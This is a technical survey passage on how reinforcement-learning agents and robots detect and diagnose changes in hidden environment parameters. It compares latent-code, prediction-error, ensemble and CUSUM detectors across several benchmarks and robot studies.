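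Increasing gravity by 4.9 moves the code by 0.30 at the lower end of the range, but by only 0.06 beyond the upper end. Even arbitrarily strong gravity could not move the code more than 0.10 past its value at the upper end.

A detector might measure how far a code lies from the average training code. If the training gravities were evenly spread, that average is 0.727. The code for 19.6 lies 0.23 from it and the code for 4.9 lies 0.27 from it, so the detector would rate the familiar 4.9 as more unusual than the unseen 19.6. Measuring the distance to the nearest training code avoids this mistake, but noise can still hide the gap of 0.06 between the codes for 14.7 and 19.6. If the code varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 0.03, a threshold that gives false alarms in 1% of episodes at 14.7 would miss 19.6 in about 61% of episodes.

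A controller may still perform well with a code that levels off, and such a code is one possible explanation for DALI's extrapolation results. Röder and colleagues evaluated DALI by measuring its returns and the effects of altering its code, but neither test shows whether the code could be used to detect a new setting.

### Comparing predictions with outcomes

Many detectors for changed dynamics ignore the code and check whether a model's predictions come true. In the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM), which Haider and colleagues proposed in 2023, several networks learn from familiar experience to predict a Gaussian distribution over the next state, given the current state and action. During operation, each network $m$ draws several samples $\hat s^{(m,k)}_{t+1}$, and the anomaly score is the squared distance from the actual next state to the closest one:

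$$A_t=\min_{m,k}\big\|s_{t+1}-\hat s^{(m,k)}_{t+1}\big\|^2.$$

The score is high only if every sample missed. This prevents false alarms in noisy environments, but it also hides any change smaller than the usual spread of outcomes.

Hidden parameters widen the spread of outcomes that a model has to treat as normal. A mountain-car model without memory, trained on gravities of 75%, 100% and 125%, has to accept the outcomes under all three, so it can't detect a jump from 75% to 125% mid-episode. The outcome under 140% gravity is also only two standard deviations from the centre of a Gaussian fitted to those three outcomes, so some samples from the Gaussian will land near it.

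A model that receives a latent code can make narrower predictions, but if it extrapolates correctly to 150% gravity, its error stays low and the new setting goes undetected. Prediction error measures how wrong the model is, not whether the setting is new. That may be enough for a controller, but an engineer who has approved a robot only for the range tested also needs to know when a setting falls outside it.

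In principle, if an unseen setting behaves differently from a familiar one in the states visited, either the code or the prediction error will change. If both settings get exactly the same code, the predictor makes the same predictions for both, so a predictor that is right about the familiar setting must be wrong about the new one, and the error rises. If the predictions stay accurate, the code must have changed. The change may be small, since a predictor could undo the tanh above and recover 19.6 from a code of 0.961. No method can use motion to distinguish settings that produce identical motion.

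Detection studies usually report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen score from changed conditions exceeds one from normal conditions. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, built an early benchmark for prediction-error detectors. They ran a trained policy in seven simulated environments and introduced one of eight changes at a random moment. Four changes corrupted the sensors. The other four altered the dynamics through wind from the left, wind from the right, different gravity, or different physical properties of the agent. They kept the changes too small to cause an immediate crash, because any detector would detect a crash. In four of the environments, for example, gravity rose from 9.8 to at most 10.5.

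Changed dynamics were harder to detect than sensor faults, even though they tended to reduce the agents' rewards more. Averaged over four kinds of prediction model, the AUROC was 0.92 to 0.96 for sensor faults, depending on the environment, but only 0.77 to 0.83 for changed dynamics. Memory helped, as one would expect for quantities that a single observation doesn't reveal. On Acrobot, the AUROC was 0.89 for a recurrent model and 0.78 for a version that received only a window of recent observations.

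The alarms were less useful than these scores suggest. Danesh and Fern found false alarms on roughly 10% of normal time steps and say this must improve by orders of magnitude. A detector that raised alarms at random on 10% of steps would take about ten steps on average to detect a change, so average delays of 5.3 to 7.5 steps are not much better than chance.

Prediction error is even less informative if the model keeps learning. In *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026) permanently halved the motor gain of a simulated walker and let the agent continue training. The agent averaged a return of 177 with all its stored experience and 323 with only the newest data. Giving less weight to transitions with high prediction error, to discount outdated ones, resulted in a return of 163, probably because the model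 had trained on the old transitions and still predicted them well. A novelty detector probably needs a frozen model too, because a model that trains on the new setting will soon predict it well.

### Familiar settings in unfamiliar states

Predictions can also fail in a familiar setting when the agent reaches a state its model has learned little about. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues found a clear case of this while testing a detector for image-based world models (*Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, 2023; final version 2025).

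Their detector uses DreamerV2, an earlier version of the Dreamer algorithm described above. Its memory $h_t$ yields a prediction of the latent state $z_t$, which the model revises when it receives the image $x_t$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the revised and the predicted distributions measures surprise. The detector raises an alarm when this inequality fails:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big[p(z_t\mid h_t,x_t)\,\|\,p(z_t\mid h_t)\big]\;\le\;\mathrm{KL}\big[p(z_t\mid h_t,x_t)\,\|\,p(z_t\mid h_0)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big[p(z_t\mid h_t,x_t)\,\|\,p(z_t\mid h_0,x_t)\big],$$

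where $h_0$ is an empty memory. The right-hand side measures how much the image helps a model that remembers nothing. In familiar conditions, the memory predicts well and the left-hand side is smaller. After a change, the memory predicts the wrong image, so surprise rises, while an image the model can't interpret provides less help. Nobody has to choose a threshold, which would require some idea of the changes to expect.

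False-positive rates were at most 1% in every environment tested. On the control tasks, Danesh and Fern's recurrent detector averaged 27.5%. How well the new method detected a change depended heavily on what had changed:

| Environment | Change | AUROC | Average delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, a video game | Cars become invisible | At least 0.99 | At most 0.01 |
| Seaquest, a video game | Gravity | 0.949 | 45.8 |
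| Walker | Low / high friction | 0.961 / at least 0.99 | 17.3 / 5.9 |
| Humanoid | Low / high friction | 0.748 / 0.845 | 59.8 / 18.8 |
| Cartpole | Low / high damping | 0.784 / 0.770 | 20.2 / 25.0 |
| Quadruped | Low / high damping | 0.512 / 0.507 | 89.8 / 112.9 |

Changes visible in a single image were easy to detect, but changes in physical parameters were often hard. Detection of changes in Quadruped's damping was at chance level, including with Danesh and Fern's detector. The detection delays there may also reflect chance, because a detector that raised alarms at random on 1% of steps would take about 100 steps to catch a change.

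The false alarms appeared in a small grid world where the agent learned to walk from left to right through a door to a goal. Zollicoffer and colleagues then disabled the goal. After reaching it with no effect, the agent turned round. It had rarely seen the door from that side, so the detector flagged the view as new. The detector's accuracy was 0.49 when only contact with the disabled goal counted as novel. Accuracy rose to 0.91 when the agent had trained from both sides of the door. A drone with a familiar payload could cause a similar false alarm by diving unusually steeply.

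### Disagreement between models

Another common detector trains several models on the same kind of data and measures how much their predictions differ:

$$A_t=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big\|\hat s^{(m)}_{t+1}-\bar s_{t+1}\big\|^2,$$

where $\bar s_{t+1}$ is the average prediction. The models tend to agree where they had plenty of training data and to diverge elsewhere.

This formula doesn't use the actual next state. If the models receive only the current state and action, they disagree by the same amount under 100% and 150% gravity when the car's position, velocity and action are the same. The score can rise only after the stronger gravity has moved the car into unfamiliar states, so it is even worse than prediction error at distinguishing an unfamiliar setting from an unfamiliar state. If the models also receive recent history, the score can rise sooner because the history itself is unusual,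 but the models may still all make the same wrong prediction, which would keep the score low.

In *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021) measured disagreement in the policy network's outputs rather than in predicted states. They compared ensembles with two methods that run one network repeatedly while randomly disabling some of its units or connections. They changed cartpole's gravity, masses, pole length and motor force to between a tenth and ten times their normal values, and the pendulum's parameters by factors of up to 20.

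Their headline results are the best of five trials. The ensemble reached an AUROC of 0.993 on cartpole with a pole four times the normal length, but averaged 0.883. Disabling random connections reached 0.992 at eight times normal gravity, but averaged 0.824. On the pendulum, no method averaged above 0.69 in any reported setting, even at five times normal gravity. A pendulum swings through nearly the same angles whatever the gravity, which may be why a score based on the current state detects new settings so poorly.

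### Distance and density in the latent space

A detector can also test whether the latent code itself is familiar, by measuring its distance to the nearest training codes or estimating the density of training codes around it. *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* (2026) lists nearest-neighbour distance among the common choices for latent world models, along with ensemble disagreement and a score from a learned map to a Gaussian. In such models the latent space usually describes the state. A detector for hidden parameters would apply the same calculations to the output of the context encoder, which would have to exclude information about the transient state, as Reale and Russell's shuffling encourages. Otherwise this detector, too, could flag an unfamiliar position as a new parameter setting.

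One can set the threshold using familiar data held out from training. With 99 held-out scores, the threshold can be the 95th smallest. Another score from familiar data then has at least a 95% chance of being at or below the threshold, provided that all 100 scores are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely. *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* points out that this guarantee may not hold when the policy changes, and that calibration doesn't guarantee the detection of anything new.

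As with probes, a whole episode counts as only one example of a hidden parameter. Calibrating a drone's detector with 99 scores therefore requires 99 separate flights, with payloads drawn from the same distribution as in operation.

### Statistics of longer stretches

Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* that one-step predictions miss changes that show up only over time. They distinguish sensory anomalies, which alter what the agent observes, from semantic ones, which alter the dynamics. In their new tests, each episode had noise from the start. At a random moment, the noise became correlated between consecutive steps, or between steps two apart, without becoming stronger. PEDM averaged 0.59 when the noise affected observations and 0.57 when it affected the state.

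Their alternative, DEXTER, takes the last ten values of each state variable and computes 794 statistics from them, such as medians and correlations over time. An isolation forest, which is a set of decision trees that split the data at random, then scores these statistics. A point counts as unusual if a few splits are enough to separate it from the rest. DEXTER had the highest AUROC in 30 of the 32 tests with correlated noise.

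Changes in body mass are closer to the subject of hidden parameters, and there the results were mixed. For the delays below, both detectors added up their scores over time, and episodes ended after about 200 steps:

| Task and change in body mass | PEDM: AUROC | DEXTER: AUROC | PEDM: delay | DEXTER: delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, minor | 0.60 | 0.75 | 151 | 46 |
| Cartpole, severe | 0.90 | 0.66 | 3 | 51 |
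| Reacher (a robot arm), minor | 0.64 | 0.71 | 199 | 54 |
| Reacher, severe | 0.56 | 0.73 | 201 | 52 |

PEDM detected the severe change on cartpole almost immediately but rarely detected either change on the arm. DEXTER took about 50 steps to detect the change in every case. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining the two.

Most of DEXTER's statistics may be unnecessary. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) keeps the isolation forests but uses only two numbers per state variable: the average over the window, and a measure of how close the latest value is to the earlier ones. They report about five percentage points more accuracy than strong alternatives, with roughly 600 times less computation. Both numbers describe only the states visited, not the actions, so they can't distinguish a change in the environment from a change in the policy.

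### New combinations of familiar values

DEXTER and DEEDEE score each state variable separately and average the results. This approach would miss new combinations of familiar parameter values if it were applied to a disentangled code.

Suppose a drone carried heavy payloads on hot days and light ones on cold days during training, so that payload $p$ and temperature $T$ had a correlation $\rho$ of 0.9. Both are in standard deviations from their averages. The drone now flies with a heavy payload ($p=1.5$) on a cold day ($T=-1.5$). Neither value is unusual, since about 13% of training flights had a payload at least this far from average. The squared Mahalanobis distance, which takes the correlation into account, is

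$$D^2=\frac{p^2-2\rho\,pT+T^2}{1-\rho^2}.$$

It is 45 for this flight and 2.4 for the same payload on an equally hot day. If the training values follow a Gaussian distribution, 99% of training flights score below 9.2, so a joint check flags this flight even though the separate checks do not.

Disentanglement doesn't help with this detection. Replacing $p$ and $T$ by $p+T$ and $p-T$, or by any other invertible linear mixture, leaves $D^2$ unchanged. When each value is checked separately, the mixed code does better, because $p-T$ had a standard deviation of only 0.45 in training and its value on this flight is 3, almost seven standard deviations from the average. The separated code does make it possible to identify the parameter when a single value is out of range.

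Using Mahalanobis distance assumes that the familiar settings form an ellipse. For other shapes, such as a rectangle with one corner missing, one can estimate the density from the training codes near the new code. This takes far more data as parameters are added. Dividing each parameter's range into ten intervals gives 100 combinations of intervals for two parameters and 10,000 for four. With two parameters, Prasanna and colleagues' 100 training pairs would average one per combination, too few to tell a real gap from an accidental one.

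### Eight detectors on a lunar lander

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on nine kinds of anomaly, using one trained policy for the simulated spacecraft LunarLander. The detectors were based on PEDM, ensemble disagreement, Mahalanobis distance, kernel density, statistics of recent time steps, an autoencoder's reconstruction error, a running total of deviations, and the speed at which neighbouring trajectories diverge. Each detector learned from 30 normal episodes of up to 500 steps and was then tested on 20 episodes per anomaly, with the anomaly starting at step 166.

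Five anomalies altered the recorded observations, and four live anomalies acted on the lander while it flew. One live anomaly multiplied each change in the state by 2.2, another did this only while the main engine fired, and a third raised the factor gradually over 200 steps. In the fourth, an actuator kept repeating one action. The table shows which detector had the highest AUROC for each live anomaly and which raised an alarm soonest. The longest possible delay is 334 steps, which is also recorded when no alarm occurs.

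| Anomaly | Highest AUROC | Delay | Fastest detector | AUROC | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck actuator | Density, 0.919 | 45 | Mahalanobis | 0.889 | 32 |
| Larger state changes | PEDM, 0.927 | 297 | Recent statistics | 0.899 | 27 |
| Gradual increase | PEDM, 0.869 | 326 | Recent statistics | 0.799 | 81 |
| Only with main engine | PEDM, 0.636 | 334 | Running total | 0.470 | 146 |

PEDM had the best average AUROC, 0.874, but also the longest average delay, 272 steps. Its scores usually rose after the change, but they seldom exceeded the alarm threshold, which was the highest score on held-out normal data. A threshold low enough to catch 95% of the affected time steps during the gradual increase would also raise alarms on 49% of the normal ones.

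Small changes were much harder to detect. When Mittag and colleagues enlarged the state changes by 15% instead of 120%, PEDM's AUROC fell from 0.927 to 0.608. Even these scores may overstate how well it would detect changes in hidden parameters, because multiplying every state change makes the lander move further than its velocity implies, which no change in mass or gravity could do.

The benchmark also includes a null baseline, which exposes a flaw in a common way of scoring detectors. Mittag and colleagues took undisturbed episodes, labelled everything after step 166 as anomalous, and calculated the AUROC. It should have been 0.5, but because the end of a landing looks different from the beginning even when nothing is wrong, the divergence detector scored 0.812, and PEDM and several others scored between 0.64 and 0.68.

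Comparing each disturbed episode with an undisturbed one at the same time steps lowered the divergence detector's average AUROC from 0.901 to 0.539 and PEDM's from 0.935 to 0.874. Danesh and Fern compared steps before and after a change within the same episode, as did Nasvytis and colleagues, so ordinary differences between earlier and later steps could have influenced their scores too.

Correcting for time doesn't separate new dynamics from new states. Mittag and colleagues warn that the density detector did well on the stuck actuator because the fault quickly carried the lander into unusual states, not because the detector identified the fault. Their "correlation break" anomaly shuffles the values of some state variables over time, which keeps each variable's distribution but breaks the relationships between variables. A detector can catch this anomaly without recognising the new combinations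 of values, because shuffling also makes each variable jump about. The AUROC of 0.999 is therefore weak evidence that a detector could recognise a heavy payload on a cold day.

### The missing comparison

A limited literature search found no study that used a disentangled code of hidden parameters as a novelty detector and compared it with prediction error, though one may exist. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) cites related work on detecting novelty in the latent space of a $\beta$-VAE and on reasoning about novelty with a weakly supervised disentangled autoencoder.

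The benchmarks above can't fill the gap. None of their detectors takes a code of hidden parameters as input, and the benchmarks generally train each agent under one normal setting. A context encoder trained with a single value of gravity has no variation to encode. In a hidden-parameter MDP, many settings are familiar, and the detector has to distinguish a new one from ordinary variation among them.

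The case for disentangled codes as warning signals therefore rests on argument. A code that excludes temporary state should stay the same during an unusual dive with a familiar payload. It can also change in a new setting even when the agent extrapolates so well that prediction error stays low. However, a code can level off as a parameter keeps changing, and separating the parameters doesn't affect the result of a joint check by Mahalanobis distance.

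An experiment could test each of these points by training one world model on many settings, then comparing how well prediction error, the density of the code, and both together detect new settings at the same false-alarm rate. The test episodes would need to include values outside the training range, a withheld combination of familiar values, and familiar settings in unfamiliar states. Repeating the test with a rotated copy of the code would show whether disentanglement itself helps.

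## How can a deployed agent detect and diagnose a change in its environment?

A drone that loses half its payload mid-flight gets no signal that its dynamics have changed. It has to work out when they changed and how, then decide whether to adapt, stop or ask a person. The anomaly scores described above mainly help identify when the change happened.

### Adding up small errors

A single large prediction error is weak evidence of a change because errors fluctuate in normal conditions too. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up the excess over many steps:

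$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + e_t - \mu - k).$$

Here $e_t$ is the current error, $\mu$ is the normal error, and the slack $k$ is the excess that the test ignores. The test raises an alarm when $S_t$ reaches a threshold $h$.

Suppose the normal error is 1, the slack is 0.5 and the threshold is 4. An error of 2.5 adds 1 to the sum at every step, so the alarm sounds after 4 steps. An error of 1.6 adds only 0.1 per step, so the alarm takes 40 steps. A steady error of 1.4 lies within the slack, so the sum stays at zero and the alarm never sounds. A smaller slack would catch this error but would also cause more false alarms. The last step at which the sum was zero is an estimate of when the change began, which is useful if the alarm comes 40 steps late.

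An agent's normal error changes while it is still learning, so Yang (2026), in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, compares the error with a moving baseline. The agent, DreamerV3, controls a simulated two-legged walker. The error is the divergence between the latent state the world model predicts and the one it infers from the observation. DreamerV3 already computes this loss at every training update. Yang records it every 100 frames, subtracts the average of 100 earlier values and divides by their standard deviation. Yang then runs CUSUM on the result, with a slack of 0.5 and a threshold of 8. Yang also tried using the surprise at each new transition, but it was too weak and noisy to trigger the alarm reliably.

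In each of three runs, the alarm came 200 to 1,000 frames after gravity doubled, with no false alarm beforehand. The loss has to average at least 1.3 standard deviations above the baseline to pass the threshold within ten recorded values, so this was a large change.

The moving baseline makes slow changes hard to detect. If the loss rises steadily by less than about one standard deviation per 100 recorded values, the baseline rises with it and the sum doesn't grow, however high the loss eventually gets. A motor that wears out over months could therefore go undetected. Yang leaves gradual drift to future work.

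### Forgetting old data or starting a new model

DreamerV3 trains on a buffer of stored transitions, and after a change most of them reflect dynamics that no longer apply. Yang compared three responses. One agent kept all its data and continued training. Another kept its model but cut the buffer from about 150,000 transitions to the newest 10,000. The third restarted the parts of the world model that predict what happens next, while keeping the encoder and the policy. The table gives average returns:

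| Change | Frames since the change | Keep everything | Restart the model | Forget old data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity doubled | First 30,000 | 268 | 171 | 323 |
| Gravity doubled | 30,000 to 90,000 | 256 | 441 | 459 |
| Motor strength halved | First 30,000 | 172 | 183 | 278 |
| Motor strength halved | 30,000 to 90,000 | 173 | 440 | 467 |

Forgetting recovered fastest, but its later lead over restarting is within the variation between runs. Yang's explanation is that the encoder remains valid because these changes affect how states evolve but not how observations correspond to states.

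In this comparison, each response began exactly when the dynamics changed, so the table doesn't test the alarm. Yang tested the full system, in which the alarm triggers the response, only with doubled gravity. Forgetting still beat keeping everything in that test, by about 203 in the later period. All the runs also started from the same trained agent, so they are little evidence of how results would vary between agents.

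Discarding old data can also hurt performance. When gravity rose by only 50%, the agent that kept all its data recovered to a return of about 900, roughly its level before the change, while the agent that discarded old data levelled off at about 716. Old data also help when old conditions return. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, motor strength alternated between normal and half every 20,000 frames. An agent that kept all its data averaged 481, compared with 290 for one that trained only on recent data.

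Yang and colleagues then tried to choose the response automatically. For each joint $j$ and each episode, they computed $K_j$, a measure of how strongly the joint responds to commands. It is essentially the slope of the best-fitting line through the origin in a plot of the joint's changes in velocity against its commands. Their procedure looks for jumps in $K_j$ across the recorded episodes and discards old data only if the change looks large and older data are consistently the outdated ones. It located a permanent halving of motor strength one episode after the event in all five runs, but chose the better response in only three. In the other two, it misidentified which data were outdated, and in one of these it also underestimated the size of the change. The procedure used complete recordings, so a robot making the decision during operation would have less data to use.

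### What a separated code could add

The values of $K_j$ form a simple hand-built code with one number per joint, so a drop in one of them identifies the motor affected. A disentangled latent code could likewise identify a change in payload, friction or gravity. Prediction error can't identify the cause of a change, because it rises both when a drone picks up a parcel and when it damages a rotor. The drone can adapt to the parcel and fly on, but with a damaged rotor it may need to land. Running CUSUM in both directions on each coordinate of a disentangled code would indicate which parameter had changed, whether it rose or fell.

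A code that separates the parameters is convenient for diagnosing a change, but not necessary. Suppose a code for mountain car mixes gravity $g$ and engine strength $e$ into the coordinates $(g+e,\ g-e)$. If gravity rises by 0.1, both coordinates rise by 0.1. If engine strength rises by 0.1, the first coordinate rises by 0.1 and the second falls by 0.1. Anyone who has used episodes with known parameters to work out the mixture can tell these changes apart. A separated code also requires some labelled episodes, to establish which parameter each coordinate represents.

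The code is more informative in combination with the prediction error that remains after the code has settled:

| Latent code | Remaining error | Likely situation | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves within the training range | Normal | A familiar kind of change | Adapt |
| Moves beyond the training range | Normal | The model is extrapolating well so far | Adapt cautiously and inform a person |
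| Moves | High | No setting the model can represent fits | Stop or ask a person |
| Stays put | High | The code doesn't represent what changed | Stop or ask a person |
| Stays put | Normal | No change, or one with no effect on present motion | Continue, but test idle parts before a new task |

This scheme requires an encoder that discards old evidence. If the encoder averages over the whole episode and the payload changes after 1,000 steps, the average takes another 1,000 steps to move halfway to the new value. An encoder that uses only recent steps responds faster, but its estimates are noisier.

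A wrong diagnosis can also go unnoticed. For example, an operator who relied on Xu and colleagues' code could mistake stiff joints for a heavier load, and would have no reason to doubt the diagnosis if the predictions remained accurate.

### A robot arm with an unknown load

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Informed Causal Reasoning for Nonstationary Robot Dynamics*, built a model whose code can be compared with known physical quantities. A simulated seven-joint arm carries a cube whose mass and centre of mass are hidden. An encoder reads the last 12 steps of joint positions, velocities and torques, which span 240 milliseconds, and outputs a code $z$ of four numbers. The code adjusts the arm's inertia matrix $H$ and potential energy $V$ in the equation of motion

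$$H_z(q)\,\ddot q + c_z(q,\dot q) + \nabla V_z(q) = \tau,$$

where $q$ is the vector of joint angles, $\tau$ is the vector of torques and $c_z$ contains the velocity-dependent forces, which follow from $H_z$. The code can therefore affect predictions only through inertia and gravity, as a real load does. During training, a contrastive loss uses labels to pull together the codes of loads with similar mass and centre of mass. The model doesn't need the labels afterwards.

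Training covered loads from 0.1 to 2 kg. In the main test, the load rose steadily from 0.1 to 4 kg while the arm traced a figure eight. Predicting 300 milliseconds ahead, the model misplaced the cube by an average of 4.9 cm within the training range and 6.8 cm above it. Five other models did worse in both ranges. Their lowest errors, which came from two different models, were 6.1 cm within the range and 11.2 cm above it.

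The code closely tracked the load's mass along its main direction of variation, and kept rising for loads above 2 kg. When the load jumped from 0.1 to 2 kg, the model's gravity and inertia terms for the shoulder joint completed 90% of the correct change within 200 milliseconds. The predictions also depended on the code. When Lee and colleagues replaced the code for a 3 kg load with the average code for 0.1 kg, the predicted arm drifted upwards and the error grew to 25.8 cm.

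The codes showed no visible ordering by centre of mass, even though the training loss used labels for it. Lee and colleagues point out that shifts in the centre of mass during training produced only about 5% as much torque as the differences in mass. An operator could therefore learn from this code that the load had become heavier, but probably not that it had shifted in the gripper.

Lee and colleagues did not test an alarm or a decision based on the code. The codes for different masses overlap and also vary with the arm's motion, so an alarm would have to allow for both. The tests of changing conditions varied only the load's mass, so they can't show whether a stiff joint would look like a heavier load.

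### Faults that leave no trace

If a robot's current task never uses its wrist, a weak wrist motor has no effect on its recorded motion, so neither prediction error nor a latent code can reveal the fault. Similarly, a pendulum's motion contains no information about $mL^2$ if the motor never runs. Because the next task may depend on the wrist, Nguyen and Huynh (2026) have the agent make test movements before it knows its next task in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*.

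Each test movement targets one actuator. Let $\mathbf r$ be the difference between the observed response and the response expected from a healthy robot, and $\mathbf h$ the difference that a fault of known size would cause. The score

$$u = \frac{\mathbf r\cdot\mathbf h}{\|\mathbf h\|}$$

is large when the response deviates in the direction that the fault predicts. The method sorts this score into coarse categories and uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that each actuator is faulty.

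The method uses the exact size of the deviation in a separate estimate of $G$, the fraction of its strength that the actuator retains. It updates this estimate only if the category favours a fault over normal operation. The search for the faulty actuator doesn't use this estimate, so a poor model of severity can't cause the method to pick the wrong actuator.

To compensate, the agent multiplies its commands to the actuator by

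$$c = \frac{\mathbb E[G]}{\mathbb E[G^2]}.$$

An uncertain diagnosis allows only a weak correction. If the robot is certain that an actuator retains 35% of its strength, the command multiplier $c$ is about 2.86, which restores the intended force unless the command reaches its limit. If the actuator is equally likely to be healthy or at 35%, $c$ is only 1.20, and the actuator produces 42% of the intended force if it is faulty and 120% if it is healthy.

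Nguyen and Huynh compared their method with others that used the same library of test movements, the same recovery procedure and the same fallback policy. The table includes one of these, Bayes-Risk, which chooses movements by their expected value for the decision. The returns are those of the policy that the agent actually ran, whether corrected or fallback:

| Simulated robot | Faults detected, Bayes-Risk | Faults detected, new method | Return, Bayes-Risk | Return, new method |
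|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 98.5% | 98.5% | 0.892 | 0.994 |
| HalfCheetah | 33.0% | 75.0% | 0.969 | 0.987 |
| Walker2d | 77.0% | 73.5% | 0.960 | 0.991 |
| Ant | 29.5% | 55.5% | 0.971 | 0.973 |
| Humanoid | 24.0% | 16.5% | 0.992 | 0.992 |
| Swimmer | 99.0% | 99.5% | 0.995 | 0.999 |

On Hopper, both methods detected the same share of faults, but the new method had a much higher return, which suggests that the gain came from a better estimate of severity. On Ant, detection mattered little, since another comparison method found only 6% of the faults and still had the highest return, 0.977. The new method's advantage was largest for severe faults. With actuators at 20% of their strength, it averaged 0.850 over four robots, compared with 0.689 for the best alternative. In a test with actuators at 70%, it did no better than the best alternatives.

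These experiments support the idea that it helps to know which part has changed and by how much. They don't show that a learned code can supply this information, because the method starts with a list of actuators and assumes that at most one is faulty. Each test movement also starts from a prescribed condition, which a robot in the middle of a job may be unable to reach.

### Is the agent still fit for the task?

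In competency self-assessment, an agent estimates how well it can perform a task under present conditions. Reale and Russell developed their method for this purpose at Draper, an engineering research company. Their metric space could support such an estimate if the reference trajectories were labeled with success or failure as well as parameter values. However, trajectories that are close together in this space can have different outcomes, as in the mountain car example with 50% and 60% gravity.

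Nguyen and Huynh estimate the outcome directly. For each possible next task, their agent predicts the mean $\hat\mu$ and standard deviation $\hat\sigma$ of its return, then calculates the lower bound

$$L = \hat\mu - \hat\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}}.$$

If the predictions are well calibrated, the return is at least $L$ with probability $1-\alpha$ or more. For $\alpha = 0.1$, $L$ is three standard deviations below the mean. The agent runs the corrected policy if $L$ meets a required minimum and otherwise switches to the fallback. The agent could ask a person instead of using the fallback, but the experiments don't include this option.

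The bound was unreliable for faults whose severities were absent from the calibration data. The violation rate was 26.7%, even though the agent chose the fallback in 64% of cases. Much of this caution came from a rule that ignores severity evidence unless the category favours a fault, but the rule reduced violations only slightly. When Nguyen and Huynh removed it, the agent chose the fallback in only 15% of cases and the violation rate rose to 29.3%.

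### Rapid Motor Adaptation on physical robots

Xu and colleagues used Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA) as a baseline. In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) trained the method in simulation and ran it without further training on the A1, a four-legged robot weighing about 12 kg. In simulation, a network compresses the true values of 17 quantities, including payload, motor strengths and friction, into a code of eight numbers for the policy. An adaptation module then learns to estimate this code from the last 50 time steps, or half a second. On the robot, the module updates the code ten times a second, while the policy acts a hundred times a second.

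The adaptation module trains on trajectories the policy produces while using the module's own estimates, which are poor at first. These trajectories include the stumbles that follow a wrong estimate, which would be missing if the module trained only on smooth walking with the correct code.

In one experiment, Kumar and colleagues covered the robot's feet in plastic and had it cross an oiled plastic sheet, which it did in 90% of the runs. In the one run they plotted, two of the eight numbers shifted when the feet began to slip. The gait then roughly regained its original rhythm, with slightly higher knee torque, but the two numbers stayed shifted while the surface remained slippery. In other tests, the robot carried up to 12 kg with a high success rate, although it had trained with payloads of at most 6 kg.

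RMA doesn't try to identify which parameter changed. Kumar and colleagues argue that its code need not be physically correct as long as it leads to the right action, and that compression helps when different parameters have identical effects. Simulated tests with frequently changing parameters support this argument. RMA succeeded in 73.5% of episodes, compared with 76.2% for a policy that received the true code and 56.5% for a version that estimated the physical parameters themselves. But the code has eight numbers for 17 quantities, so it can't give each quantity its own number, and Kumar and colleagues don't show that the two numbers that shifted on the oil respond only to friction.

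*Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots* (2022) extends the method to Cassie, a life-sized two-legged robot. It adds another round of reinforcement learning, in which the policy uses the adaptation module's imperfect estimates and learns to cope with their errors. Cassie then walked on foam, slippery surfaces and rough ground, and towed a payload. A policy that tolerates wrong estimates is safer to run, but its behaviour gives an operator fewer signs that the estimates are wrong.

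### Agents without a parameter code

Some agents adapt without a separate code for the environment. With in-context reinforcement learning, a sequence model such as a transformer uses a history of observations, actions and rewards to choose better actions while its weights stay fixed. One way to train such a model is algorithm distillation, in which it learns to imitate another algorithm's whole learning history, including the improvement over time.

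Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, survey what happens when the environment changes while this history accumulates. Old evidence can mislead the agent. If the input contains 1,000 transitions and a drone's payload changed 100 transitions ago, 90% of the evidence comes from the old payload. Deleting the old evidence is risky because, as with DreamerV3's stored data, it becomes useful again if the old conditions return. If the rewards change, the agent has to reinterpret past feedback, and if the controls change, the same actions have different effects.

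Run and Ding argue that average return and performance on new tasks can't establish whether an agent adapts to change. They want evaluations to measure recovery after a change and sensitivity to outdated context, while varying how often changes occur and how easily the agent can observe them. These agents are also harder for people to monitor because they provide no short parameter code to plot. A probe might recover payload mass from the network's internal activity, but Tan and colleagues' experiments showed that a parameter can be readable without affecting a model's predictions correctly.

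### When adaptation hides the change

An agent that adapts well behaves steadily even as its environment changes, so an operator may get no warning. Jitendra Malik, who led the work on RMA, said in UC Tech News' *New AI Strategy Enables Robots to Rapidly Adapt to Real-world Environments* that "from day one, the RMA policy assumes that the environment will be new". Suppose a task needs 60% of a motor's original strength, and the controller compensates for wear by sending larger commands. The robot performs normally until the motor has lost 40% of its strength, then begins to fail. Until then, its speed and gait don't show that its spare strength is shrinking.

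Fast adaptation can also prevent an alarm based on prediction error from going off. In the CUSUM example, suppose a permanent change in the environment raises the error to 2.5, but the code adjusts after three steps and brings the error back to 1. The sum peaks at 3, below the threshold of 4, and then falls by 0.5 per step, so the alarm never goes off.

An operator can monitor the code instead. This might work because, in the run on the oily sheet, the code still reflected the slippery surface after the gait had recovered. However, Kumar and colleagues plotted only two of the code's eight numbers in that run and did not measure how often the numbers shift on ordinary ground, so the rate of false alarms is unknown. A code that levels off would also understate a large change, and no code would reveal a fault in an actuator that is not in use.

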